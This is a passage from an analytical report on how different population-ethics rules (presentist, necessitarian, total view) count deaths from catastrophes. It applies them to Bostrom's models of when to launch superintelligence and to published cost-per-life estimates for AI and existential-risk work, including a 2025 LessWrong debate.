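The loose necessitarian can match the girl with a child who would have been born that year in peacetime. About 900 million children are born during the famine, compared with 1.3 billion in the peaceful decade, so each child of the famine has a counterpart. The girl lives for three years and her counterpart lives to eighty, so the loss is 77 years. That seems a fair account of what is bad about the famine. The other 400 million peacetime children have no counterparts, and the loose necessitarian ignores them.

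By 2041 the girl is alive and hungry, so every rule counts her when an official decides that year whether to send grain.

### Births that never happen

None of the near-termist rules counts the missing 400 million as deaths, but a presentist can count the disappointment of couples alive now who wanted children and could not have them. An actualist who thinks that existing is a benefit ignores the 400 million if the war happens, but credits the government with their lives if it prevents the war. The total view counts their lives whether or not the war happens. At 80 years each, they come to 32 billion years.

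Some of these births may only be delayed, since a couple who put off having a child during the famine may have one afterwards. On the total view, the later child makes up for the earlier one. The number of lives a partial catastrophe prevents in the long run therefore depends on whether the population recovers.

A famous argument of Parfit's depends on the same question. He compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone, and thought the difference between the last two was much greater than the difference between the first two. On any near-termist rule, the last 1% counts the same as any other 1%, roughly 0.1 billion people. Parfit gave it more weight because extinction also prevents every later generation, whereas survivors can rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept for the sake of argument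 that the number of good lives is what matters, and ask whether standard economic models of population support the assumption that survivors can rebuild.

They imagine governments that care only about current lives and divide a fixed budget among several risks. Let U be the share of current lives that continue after an event, so that U is 1 if nothing happens, 0.5 if half the population dies and 0 if everybody does. Sensible governments keep moving money between risks until the last dollar does equal good everywhere, as measured by U. A donor who also cares about the future then adds a little money. Let W be the share of all lives, current and future, that remains after the event. The value of the donor's dollar is proportional to:

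(loss in W) / (loss in U)

For extinction, both losses are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If half the population dies and the survivors' descendants soon restore its former size, the loss in W is tiny and the ratio is close to 0, so the donor should concentrate on preventing extinction. If the population stays at half its former size permanently, both losses are 50% and the ratio is 1. Preventing the smaller catastrophe is then worth as much to the donor, per dollar, as preventing extinction.

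Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of how many children people have.

- **Social norms.** Families aim for whatever size their culture regards as ideal. Losing half the population doesn't change the ideal, so the population stays half as large as it would have been until the norms themselves change. The ratio is 1 for catastrophes of every size.
- **Malthus.** Land and other natural resources limit the population. After a disaster each survivor has more of them, can afford more children and has them, until the old numbers return. This is the only one of the three models that clearly supports Parfit's assumption.
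- **Barro and Becker.** Labour becomes scarce after a disaster, so wages rise. Parents can afford more children, but time spent raising them costs more in lost pay. In the economists' calibration, the first effect is stronger when fewer than about 13% of people die, so the population partly recovers. After larger losses the second effect wins and the population ends up even smaller than the disaster left it. The ratio is highest when about 35% die.

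Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on the exact numbers from the third model, which is Malthusian. Most economists think that the Malthusian model fits the modern world badly, because birth rates have fallen as people have become richer. Alexandrie and Eden mention that scarcity might still return, because evolution may favour people who want large families, or because AI might multiply machine labour until energy or land runs short.

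Their firmest result concerns disasters that destroy property along with people. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of all factories, houses and other capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages stay the same, so in the standard economic models survivors have as many children each as they would have had without the war, and the population is permanently half the size it would otherwise have been. The result ignores the possibility that a smaller population invents less.

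In this framework, near-termist accounting could lead to much the same priorities as the total view if populations don't recover after a catastrophe. A donor who cares about all future lives would then have no special reason to favor work on extinction risks over smaller catastrophes, and counting deaths in the coming decades would be a fair guide to where to give. That count is a poor guide if populations do recover, because it gives extinction too little weight. For disasters that kill all ages equally, the choice between presentism and the everyone-alive rule doesn't affect the ratio, since the same fraction of people die under both. But the framework assumes that governments already spend their money well and can buy protection against each risk separately. In practice, the same laboratory or stockpile protects people against both mild and severe pandemics.

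The two ways of counting give different results when a project mainly affects births. Alexandrie and Eden propose giving out bed nets against malaria, at about $5,000 per life saved, and adding enough capital for each person saved to keep capital per head constant. World income from capital is about $4,000 per person. If capital earns 10% a year before wear and tear, the added capital is $4,000 / 0.1 = $40,000 per person saved, so the package costs about $45,000 per life.

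A near-termist should buy the nets alone, since the capital multiplies the price by nine and saves nobody else. On the total view the package looks extraordinary. Spending $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life, which enlarges a population of 8 billion by a minute fraction. If that fraction lasts for ever and 10²⁴ people are still to come, the $100 adds:

0.0022 × 10²⁴ / (8 × 10⁹) = 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives

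This is about 1,000 times the estimate they cite for spending the same sum on preventing engineered and natural pandemics. They don't recommend the package and caution that the figure is valid only if the Barro-Becker model holds indefinitely.

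## Choosing when to build: how the rules judge delay

In the examples so far, the catastrophe had a fixed date, and the question was whom it would kill. But governments and AI companies can partly control that date through how soon they build dangerous systems. A delay gives researchers time to make the systems safer. During that time, some people die of other causes and others are born. The rules differ on whether people born during the delay count, so they can also differ on whether to wait.

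### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if only the interests of existing people matter. He calls this a person-affecting perspective, which in this report's terms is presentism.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She might die in surgery, but without it she will die anyway, and if it works she gains many healthy years. Similarly, a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing along with other diseases. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which opponents of AI development often use, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas nobody alive today is. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive now will die within decades.

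His simplest model offers two options, launching immediately or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which is about 0.07% a year and gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

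This is true for any x below about 97%. The 40 is roughly the global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus a median age of a little over 30, but using 47 would barely change the result. The 1,400 matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

### How long to wait

A patient who needs surgery might still wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's second model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant percentage each year as safety research advances, while existing people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the rate drops to m₁ = 1/1,400. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, launching after t years gives the average person this many more years of life:

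E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of them who are still alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years they then gain. The best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

When this comes out negative, the best time is now.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of existing people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also lowers existing people's chance of survival by about two points. The gain is slightly larger at first, and the formula gives a best wait of about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years.

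Discounting later years at 3% a year lowers the break-even risk for launching now or never from 97% to 44%, because 1,400 expected years are then worth only about 33 undiscounted ones, while 40 are worth about 18. Discounting can also lengthen the best delay. In the tables of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting 10.4 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 11.3 years at 3% and 12.5 years at 5%. If life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, a higher discount rate shortens the wait, because impatient people don't want to put off the better life. The waits at the same three rates are then 7.7, 6.7 and 5.7 years.

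Risk aversion matters less. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, which suggests that they value the added years less than the years they already expect. Bostrom models this with a curve from health economics, in which value rises with lifespan to the power of 0.74. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin flip, but in the simple model she would still accept a risk of death from AI of up to about 93%.

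Safety research may also speed up once the system is built, because researchers can then test it directly. Bostrom therefore often finds it best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

These delays would be longer with a more realistic death rate. The model gives everybody the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which leaves them 40 years on average. Among 8.3 billion people, that would mean 208 million deaths in the first year. The real number is 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most people die late in life. Over the next decade or so, the annual death rate among people alive today will be closer to 0.8% than to 2.5%. Using 0.8% in the formula lengthens the best wait for a 20% risk from eight months to about eleven years. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch,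 the change is smaller, from launching immediately to waiting about two years. The 97% result stays the same because it depends only on the averages.

### No births during the delay

Bostrom's models include deaths during a delay but no births. They track only the people alive at the start, and Bostrom does not discuss, in the text or the footnotes, how to count anyone born between then and the launch. He comes close in one footnote, where he notes that people may have preferences about possible future generations. In another, he warns that the launch might never happen, because each new cohort of decision-makers could have its own reasons to postpone it.

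Bostrom contrasts existing people with possible future generations whose existence depends on people's choices, and leaves the second group for later work. A child born in 2040, during a twenty-year pause, doesn't fit neatly into either group. She doesn't exist yet, but somebody will be born that year unless everyone dies first.

Bostrom's definition was once broader. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he described a person-affecting utilitarian as someone who mainly has duties to people alive now and to "those persons that will come to exist," which seems to include the child. He estimated what such a person would lose in a sudden extinction by multiplying about 40 years by the six billion people then alive. The broader definition didn't change that figure, because extinction the next day would have killed nobody else, but it does make a difference if the launch is twenty years away and people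 born in the meantime could also die.

### A twenty-year delay, counted three ways

In this example, which is not Bostrom's and uses invented risks, governments can launch a superintelligence in 2026 with a 20% risk of killing everyone, or in 2046 with a 5% risk. If the launch succeeds, nobody ever dies again.

Of the 8.3 billion people alive now, 1.3 billion die of other causes before 2046 if governments wait, leaving 7.0 billion. Another 2.65 billion are born during those twenty years and 0.13 billion of them die, leaving 2.52 billion. A launch in 2046 therefore puts 9.52 billion people at risk. If governments launch in 2026 and it goes well, 2.65 billion people are again born over the next twenty years, and all of them survive.

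The expected deaths among people alive in 2026 are:

- launch in 2026: 0.20 × 8.3 = 1.66 billion
- launch in 2046: 1.3 + (0.05 × 7.0) = 1.65 billion

A presentist would rate delaying and not delaying about equally, because the delay prevents about as many deaths from the catastrophe as it allows from old age and illness.

If we count everyone's deaths up to and including the launch in 2046, the earlier launch still has an expected toll of 1.66 billion, because any failure would come before anyone else is born. Delaying has an expected toll of 1.43 + (0.05 × 9.52) = 1.91 billion, so launching now looks better.

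Finally, if we count everyone alive after the 2046 launch, waiting looks better. Launching in 2026 gives 0.80 × (8.3 + 2.65) = 8.8 billion survivors, and waiting gives 0.95 × 9.52 = 9.0 billion.

| What to count | Launch in 2026 | Launch in 2046 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among people alive in 2026 | 1.66 billion | 1.65 billion | Tie |
| Everyone's deaths | 1.66 billion | 1.91 billion | Launch in 2026 |
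| Everyone who survives | 8.8 billion | 9.0 billion | Launch in 2046 |

Waiting can lead to both more deaths and more survivors because it leads to more people. If governments launch in 2026, there is a 20% chance that 2.65 billion people are never born, so waiting adds 0.53 billion people on average. As a result, total deaths rise by about 0.25 billion and total survivors by about 0.28 billion. This can't happen among people alive in 2026, because there are 8.3 billion of them whatever governments do, so every extra death means one fewer survivor.

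When an analyst adds up deaths, a new person can only make the total worse, by dying. She gives no credit for the person's existence, and a failed launch in 2026 adds nothing to her total for the billions of people whose births it prevents. This makes counting deaths a bad way to choose a launch date. If nobody ever cures ageing, everyone who is born eventually dies, so the surest way to minimise deaths would be to have no more births. Extinction today would bring forward 8.3 billion deaths that were coming anyway and prevent all later ones.

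Adding up survivors has the opposite effect, because each additional person who lives counts as a gain. This rule is the total view with a cut-off in 2046, so people who are neutral about making happy people can't accept it. Without the cut-off, the case for waiting becomes overwhelming. The delay in this example takes twenty years and lowers the risk of extinction by fifteen percentage points, and Bostrom calculated in 2003 that a utilitarian who counts all future lives should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to lower it by one point.

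### What is the death compared with?

Suppose governments delay the launch until 2046, and a girl called Maya is born in 2036. The launch goes wrong and she dies at ten. If the same launch had gone right, she would have lived indefinitely, so her death is a terrible loss compared with that outcome.

But the choice in 2026 was between waiting and launching immediately. If governments had launched and failed, Maya's parents would have died ten years before she was born. If they had launched and succeeded, nearly everyone's life would have changed within days, and her parents would almost certainly have had a different child. Maya would not have existed in either case, so if her ten years were happy, the decision to wait was not worse for her.

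So Maya's death is a strong reason to make the 2046 launch safer, and an official who decides in 2045 whether to go ahead must count her under every rule. Her death is much less clearly a reason to launch in 2026. An analyst who counts it as a harm of waiting is comparing it with a successful launch in 2046, then using the result to argue for a 2026 launch, after which Maya would never have lived.

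A strict necessitarian avoids this mistake by leaving out Maya and the other children conceived during the delay, since almost none of them would exist if governments launched in 2026. He counts only the 8.3 billion people already alive, so he finds the same tie as the presentist. If he also counts children already in the womb, the expected tolls are 1.68 and 1.66 billion, which is still nearly a tie.

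The loose necessitarian instead matches children across the two options. A launch in 2026 leaves an 80% chance that the 2.65 billion births happen, so he can give those children a weight of 0.8, the lowest probability that someone will fill each place. If governments wait, about 0.26 billion of the children die, either before 2046 or in the launch. Weighted, these deaths add 0.20 billion to the presentist toll, for a total of 1.85 billion, against 1.66 billion for launching now, so he prefers to launch now. Counting survivors also favors launching now, with 8.8 billion against 8.6 billion for waiting, because matching fixes the number of people he counts. As before, he has to assume that it doesn't matter which children live.

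For an actualist, the answer again depends on what governments do. If they wait, Maya and the other children who exist because of the delay are actual, and launching in 2026 would not have been better for any of them. If existing is a benefit, waiting was better for them, which breaks the tie in favour of waiting. If governments launch and succeed, a different group of children is actual, and those children have good reason to be glad that governments didn't wait.

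### Small changes to the numbers

The example's inputs were chosen to produce a tie. The next table changes only the risk of launching in 2026, so waiting always leads to 1.65 billion expected deaths among present people, 1.91 billion among everyone, and 9.0 billion survivors.

| Risk of launching in 2026 | Present people's deaths | Everyone's deaths | Everyone who survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Launch | Launch | Launch |
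| 18% | Launch | Launch | Wait |
| 20% | Tie | Launch | Wait |
| 22% | Wait | Launch | Wait |
| 25% | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The three counts disagree only if the risk is between about 17% and 23%. Estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than that, so for most people the choice of count would not change whether to launch or wait. Under all three counts, given the other inputs, someone who thinks the risk of launching today is 2% should launch, and someone who thinks it is 60% should wait.

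The assumption about medicine matters even more. Suppose a successful launch is useful but people go on dying at the usual rate. Launching in 2026 then leads to 2.7 billion expected deaths by 2046 among people alive today, compared with 1.65 billion for waiting. Waiting is also better by a wide margin on the other two counts. A presentist has a reason to hurry only if the launch would save people who would otherwise die during the delay.

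The cure could also arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a breakthrough that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now, and he accepts that a long postponement might make sense. He treats this case as a variation on the main model, though. Some critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, thought he should have estimated how likely such a breakthrough is.

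### Objections from people who want to wait

Many of the critics start from what existing people want. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's paper considers how long and how well people live but almost ignores their other preferences, including his own concern for future generations. Bostrom does discuss people who care about their relatives. An old man might accept a later launch for his grandchildren's sake, but they might accept an earlier one for his, so these preferences roughly cancel out. They do so only because the man and his grandchildren are all alive. Plenty of people in 2026 care about children they haven't had yet, but those children can't yet want an earlier launch for their parents' sake.

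Even a modest concern for humanity's survival could change the timing a lot. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time for existing people to launch in Bostrom's second model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

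One LessWrong commenter thought that counting only people who already exist was too implausible to be worth exploring, and argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's survival on remote chances of living forever. The commenter also predicted that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone otherwise lived happily until they died.

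Bostrom replied in the comments that he would not endorse the restriction all things considered. He thinks it might be part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers can learn something by working out each part separately. He added that governments behave more as if they care about their current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. That seems true, but governments also plan for people who will be born in the next few decades, whom his models omit.

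A different objection to the 97% figure starts from a footnote in the paper, which allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter inferred that the simple model would also justify killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% could then live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, yet if later generations matter even slightly, it is better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors can have children. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to the extreme inequality between those who die and those who live.

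The same commenter worried that people who care only about the living would postpone the launch forever, because each year they would recalculate and find another delay worthwhile. This doesn't happen in the model, because safety research done in the first year still counts in the second. The best policy is therefore to launch when the risk falls to a fixed level, and recalculating doesn't change that level. In reality, recalculating might push the date back somewhat, because each new calculation would include newborns, who can wait longer than the old.

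Häggström is also angry about how the paper presents its conclusions. The paper states that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions," and it lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire. Häggström calls the passage that sets later generations aside a "deniability clause" because, he says, it lets Bostrom argue for speed and then, if anyone objects, say he was only exploring one perspective. When a commenter on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said the same had happened to much of his other work.

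Häggström thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shocking that the paper doesn't mention consent. A worldwide vote would give people a say in the risks others take with their lives. But it would have the same gap as the paper's models. The 2.65 billion people born during the delay in the example could not vote in 2026, and their interests would count only if the voters considered them.

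## Do near-termist arguments change rules along the way?

Bostrom says that only existing people matter, and his models count nobody else. Not everyone is so careful. An author can easily say in the introduction that only people alive today matter, then multiply the probability of a catastrophe by a population that includes people who aren't born yet, or people who will have died of old age before the catastrophe.

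### Three questions to ask of an estimate

1. Whom does the author claim to count?
2. Which population figure goes into the calculation?
3. Over what period does the author add up the risk?

The answers have to fit together. If the risk is for this year only, today's population is right under every rule, because hardly anyone is born or dies in the meantime. If the risk runs over many years, the expected toll is a sum with one term for each year. Writing p(t) for the probability that the catastrophe happens in year t:

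presentist toll = p(2026) × S(2026) + p(2027) × S(2027) + …

For the everyone-alive rule, N replaces S.

A common shortcut is to multiply today's population by the total risk over a century. This fits neither rule, because S falls over the century and N rises. Suppose the risk is 10%, spread evenly over the next hundred years. The shortcut gives 0.1 × 8.3 billion = 830 million expected deaths. The presentist toll depends on the average of S over the century. People alive today have about 390 billion years left to live between them, nearly all within the next hundred years, so on average about 3.9 billion of them are alive at any one time. The presentist toll is therefore about 390 million. N averages about 9.8 billion if the population shrinks only slightly after 2100, so the everyone-alive toll is about 980 million. The shortcut's figure is more than twice the presentist toll and about 15%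 below the everyone-alive toll.

Measured in life-years, the shortcut happens to work well for the rule that counts everyone alive when the catastrophe occurs. A catastrophe today would take 390 billion years of life, and one at a random date in the next century would take about 410 billion under that rule. But the later catastrophe would take only about 115 billion from people alive now, so a presentist who uses the shortcut overstates the loss by a factor of more than three.

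### Lewis and two replies

Lewis gives compatible answers to all three questions. He counts the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 and says he designed the estimate for a "'one shot' single year case". He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year, and a project that spends $1 billion a year to remove one hundredth of the risk. One year of the project then lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. Multiplying that reduction by his 247 billion life-years gives 247,000 life-years saved, at about $4,000 each.

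Lewis's published figure is higher, a mean of $9,200 per life-year with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He used ranges for the inputs instead of single numbers, and the model gave an expected saving of around 330,000 years, which works out to about $3,000 per year for a $1 billion project. The mean is three times as high, presumably because he averaged the cost across scenarios, and the few in which the project achieves very little have enormous costs per year saved. The $3,000 is the right figure for a donor who wants to save as many years as possible. The choice of average therefore changes Lewis's result by a factor of three, although replacing presentism with one of the other rules doesn't change it.

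He also warns that this agreement won't last. Views on which only present people count imply "a fairly short time horizon", he says, but people who count everyone who will necessarily exist would still count everyone killed by an extinction a hundred years away. A commenter pointed out that people who hold the second view must care about population sizes or counterparts rather than particular people, which is the loose reading of necessitarianism.

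Two other commenters gave their own estimates. One had worked on a model with a 7% chance of existential catastrophe by 2050, which 10,000 researchers working for ten years would cut to 6%. At £50,000 per researcher per year, the work would cost £5 billion. In the model, the 9.8 billion people projected to be alive in 2050 each had 25 years of healthy life at risk, or 245 billion years in all. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would therefore save 2.45 billion years in expectation, at about £2 each, although the commenter thought in retrospect that the true cost was at least ten to a hundred times higher.

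The commenter remarked that 245 billion was very similar to Lewis's 247 billion, but the two totals cover different people, since roughly 4 billion of the model's 9.8 billion people had not been born in 2018. The totals agree only because the model includes more people and each loses fewer years. The commenter never claimed to count only present people, so the comparison isn't inconsistent, but a presentist shouldn't treat the model as support for Lewis's number.

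The other commenter quoted an earlier estimate about AI, meant for someone who takes the risk very seriously:

$1 billion / (0.1 × 0.01 × 8 billion) = $125 per life saved

The 0.1 is a one in ten risk that AI kills everyone within fifty years, and the 0.01 is the share of that risk removed by an extra $1 billion of safety research. The commenter described the beneficiaries as "people alive now, or during the rest of their lives". This could mean that present people benefit at some point in their lives, or that people born during those lives count too. The second reading is the intended one, because the commenter later adds "those remaining to be born during my lifetime" to the present generation.

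That is close to the everyone-alive rule, but 8 billion was roughly the population at the time. For a choice made in 2026 and a risk spread evenly over fifty years, the average number of people alive is about 9.5 billion, and the cost is $105 per life. A strict presentist would use an average of 6.3 billion and get about $160. Neither figure would have changed the commenter's conclusion, because the comparison was between AI research and a malaria charity that saves a life for $3,000 to $7,000 or more.

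### Governments and the next ten years

Shulman and Thornley write that their argument assumes "only that the present generation matters". They propose that the American government spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They conservatively assume that this would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of that reduction. Multiplying by 330 million Americans gives 181,500 lives saved.

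They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure used by the Department of Transportation, and discount the total at 7% a year for ten years. The result is $646 billion, well above the cost. They then take a step most authors omit and count only the benefit to people alive in 2025, which is about 80% of the total. This lowers the benefit to $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

They also compare the US population in 2025 with the projected number of people aged ten or over in 2035, and estimate that 6.45% of Americans alive in 2025 will die of other causes by 2035. This is the right way to calculate S(T), although it misses some deaths in a country with a lot of immigration, because the 2035 figure includes people who arrived after 2025.

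Shulman and Thornley change the rule in one footnote, and the change affects their conclusion there. The footnote repeats the calculation for readers who would rather value years of life, at $100,000 each. It starts from 14.6 billion American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2033, based on a projected population that includes children born after 2025. The benefit comes to $412 billion, which they conclude justifies the programme. If only about 80% of those years belong to people alive now, as in their main calculation, the benefit is about $330 billion, which is less than the $400 billion ceiling.

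The programme fails only narrowly. The individual items on Shulman and Thornley's list cost about $320 billion, so it would still just pay for itself if nothing went over budget. They also think that a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic than 0.1, which would multiply the benefit by five. But the result shows that even over ten years, the choice of rule can decide whether a project passes a test when the margin is thin.

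### Jones's selfish taxpayer

Jones's model has one representative person, who divides an income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI, so it doesn't need a population figure. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In the model, it is optimal for this person to spend 15.8% of income on safety every year for ten years.

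Jones calls this calculation selfish, and he keeps to presentism throughout the model by lowering the value of the person's remaining life from $10 million to $7.5 million. Subtracting ten years from a remaining forty has almost the same effect as replacing today's population with S(T), because the years people will have left in 2036 are the years they have left now minus the years they live before then.

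Jones's opening calculation is looser. It treats avoiding a 1% risk of death as worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He says that spreading this over two decades could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. But the calculation uses the full $10 million for a risk that may be twenty years away. If the risk arrived at the end of that period, his own correction would halve the $100,000, and the spending would be about 3% a year.

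Jones's model counts children born during the ten-year period as "future generations", so his baseline gives them no weight. If they equal a tenth of the present population, and each is worth what Jones assumes for a newborn (twice the value of an average American's remaining life), including them in his equations raises optimal spending from 15.8% to about 18%. If the period is twenty years and the children equal a fifth of the population, optimal spending rises from 10.2% to about 14%. Presentism therefore lowers the spending Jones recommends, and readers who care about those children have a reason to spend more.

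### A table for "current lives only"

In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) was sceptical of essays that recommend work on existential risk without appealing to future generations. He tested them by estimating, under the heading "current lives only", the cost of saving a life in various ways.

| Type of work | Cost per life saved, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
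| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

Lifland concluded that reducing existential risk was as cost-effective as the alternatives to within a factor of ten or even a hundred. Strongly prioritizing it might therefore require caring about future people after all.

The AI figure comes from this calculation:

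($100 million × 30 years) / (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375

The 8 billion is the world population in 2022. The 0.1 is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next century, and the 0.01 is the share of that risk the money would remove. So Lifland claims to count current lives but applies a hundred years of risk to today's population, which is the shortcut that fits neither rule. One reply to the post pointed out that present people would be "gradually replaced by future people" over the century, and that those who remained would have fewer years left. The reply added that correcting the mistake would strengthen Lifland's argument, because reducing existential risk would then look like worse value to anyone who cares only about the living.

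The rule can also change through an estimate's other inputs, such as the probability of catastrophe. Ord's 10% is the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Such a catastrophe need not kill everyone. If AI systems took control permanently but left people alive, longtermists would count the catastrophe in full, while near-termists would count few deaths. Multiplying the whole 10% by 8 billion assumes that every existential catastrophe would kill everyone alive.

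The first row of the table has a similar problem. It comes from a proposed fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk. Lifland acknowledged that the proposal partly reflects measures such as refuges, which might let a few survivors rebuild but wouldn't save most people alive today. A commenter added that the figure was what somebody had proposed paying, possibly with future lives in mind, and not evidence that anyone could deliver the reduction at that price.

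### One estimate under each rule

The next table redoes the $375 calculation for a choice made in 2026, with the same $3 billion cost from Lifland, the same 10% risk and the same assumption that everyone dies. The only changes are who counts and whether the risk is spread evenly over the next century or the next twenty years.

| Rule | Average number counted, century | Cost per life | Average number counted, 20 years | Cost per life |
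|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentist | 3.9 billion | $770 | 7.7 billion | $390 |
| Strict necessitarian | 4.2 billion | $710 | 8.0 billion | $375 |
| Everyone alive at the time | 9.8 billion | $305 | 8.9 billion | $335 |

The loose necessitarian agrees with the last row, on the same conditions as before, and so does the actualist if the catastrophe happens.

If the risk is spread over a century, saving a life costs two and a half times as much under the presentist rule as when everyone counts. The cost per life-year is about $26 under the presentist rule and $7 when everyone counts. Work on AI risk is still far more cost-effective than global health under all the rules, but under the presentist rule it is less cost-effective than animal welfare, at $450.

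Before a presentist gives the money to animals, though, she has to apply her rule to them too. According to the same reply, farmed chickens live between forty days and two years, and a campaign for better cages usually helps the next flock. Few of the chickens that benefit exist at the time of the donation. If animals count as people do, presentism removes nearly all the value of the campaign. Global health loses little value, because charities tend to spend donations within a year or two, so presentism excludes only the very youngest of the children they save. A fair comparison applies the same rule to both causes, and here that favours the malaria charity.

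### The LessWrong exchange of 2025

People who talk about "8 billion deaths" often haven't decided which 8 billion they mean. In 2025, some of them tried to decide in a discussion that began under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a LessWrong post that urges people to say openly what they believe about the danger.

Commenters argued about whether working for an AI company is worse than working for a tobacco company. One pointed out that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, whereas superintelligence could kill 8 billion. A user called habryka replied that extinction would be much worse than 8 billion deaths, because the future could contain far more people. Another participant asked why this mattered, and suggested that if the chance of extinction is high, 8 billion deaths already outweigh the lives that AI might save through medicine.

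Habryka thought this was far from obvious. Somebody who doesn't care about future people should give priority to making the current generation immortal, and building advanced AI is probably the best way to do that. If building it took more than fifty years, most people alive now would die of ageing first, so they might do better to accept up to a 50% risk of extinction and build it sooner. Habryka rejected this view, and thought the real risk was well above 50% anyway.

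In support, habryka posted a table that ChatGPT had made, showing how many of today's 8.23 billion people would be dead by various dates. The first ten years look right, but after that the table greatly overstates the number of deaths. The right-hand column below uses the survival figures calculated earlier from United Nations projections, with the gaps filled in.

| Years from now | Share dead, ChatGPT | Share dead, from UN projections |
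|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 7% |
| 20 | 25% | 18% |
| 30 | 49% | about 29% |
| 40 | 74% | about 40% |
| 50 | 86% | 52% |

The last row of the ChatGPT table can't be right. It leaves about 1.1 billion survivors in 2075, when about 1.8 billion of today's under-15s alone should still be alive.

The mistake makes rushing look more attractive than it is. Habryka wrote that people who care only about the living should accept a 50% chance of extinction if success would add more than about 35 years to their lives. A fair coin flip between immediate death and a longer life breaks even when success doubles the years a person has left. His figure therefore fits the ChatGPT table, which implies that people have a little over 30 years left on average. The UN-based average is 47 years, and half of today's population will be dead after nearly fifty years, not thirty. The gamble would therefore have to add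 at least 47 years to break even.

The participant who had raised the question then noticed they had been assuming that "8B-only" people would care about the 8 billion alive today and also about anyone born in the next twenty years or so. They now thought this was "basically just a policy of caring about future people", because they saw no real difference between future people who have been born by then and future people in general.

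Somebody else disagreed, on the grounds that preventing a birth feels different from waiting for a person to be born and then killing them. If someone acts today in a way that reliably ends the human race in 2035, this commenter saw three ways to count the cost:

1. the people alive in both 2025 and 2035
2. everyone alive in 2035
3. everyone alive in 2035 and, perhaps at a discount, all the descendants they would have had

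The first is the presentist toll, about 7.6 billion, and the second is the everyone-alive toll, about 8.9 billion. The third has no obvious upper limit. The commenter guessed that the first intuition would be the rarest and suggested calling the extra people in the second toll "future-present" and those in the third "future-future".

Both commenters are partly right. Counting children born before 2035 means caring about future people, so anyone who counts them has given up presentism, the view that only the living matter. But they don't have to accept the third toll, which also counts people the catastrophe prevents from being born.

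The rest of the thread returned to timing. Habryka argued that anyone who consistently accepted a 1% risk of extinction for each year of faster progress would probably cause extinction within a century. A 1% risk repeated a hundred times gives a 63% chance of disaster. Another commenter replied that people would take the AI gamble once, and might face no comparable trade afterwards. The same commenter thought someone who cared only about living people should still support massive spending on safety, and perhaps a ten-year delay before building AI far beyond human ability. A third asked why nobody proposed spending the AI industry's $200 billion a year directly on research into ageing, and habryka answered that humanity isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand.

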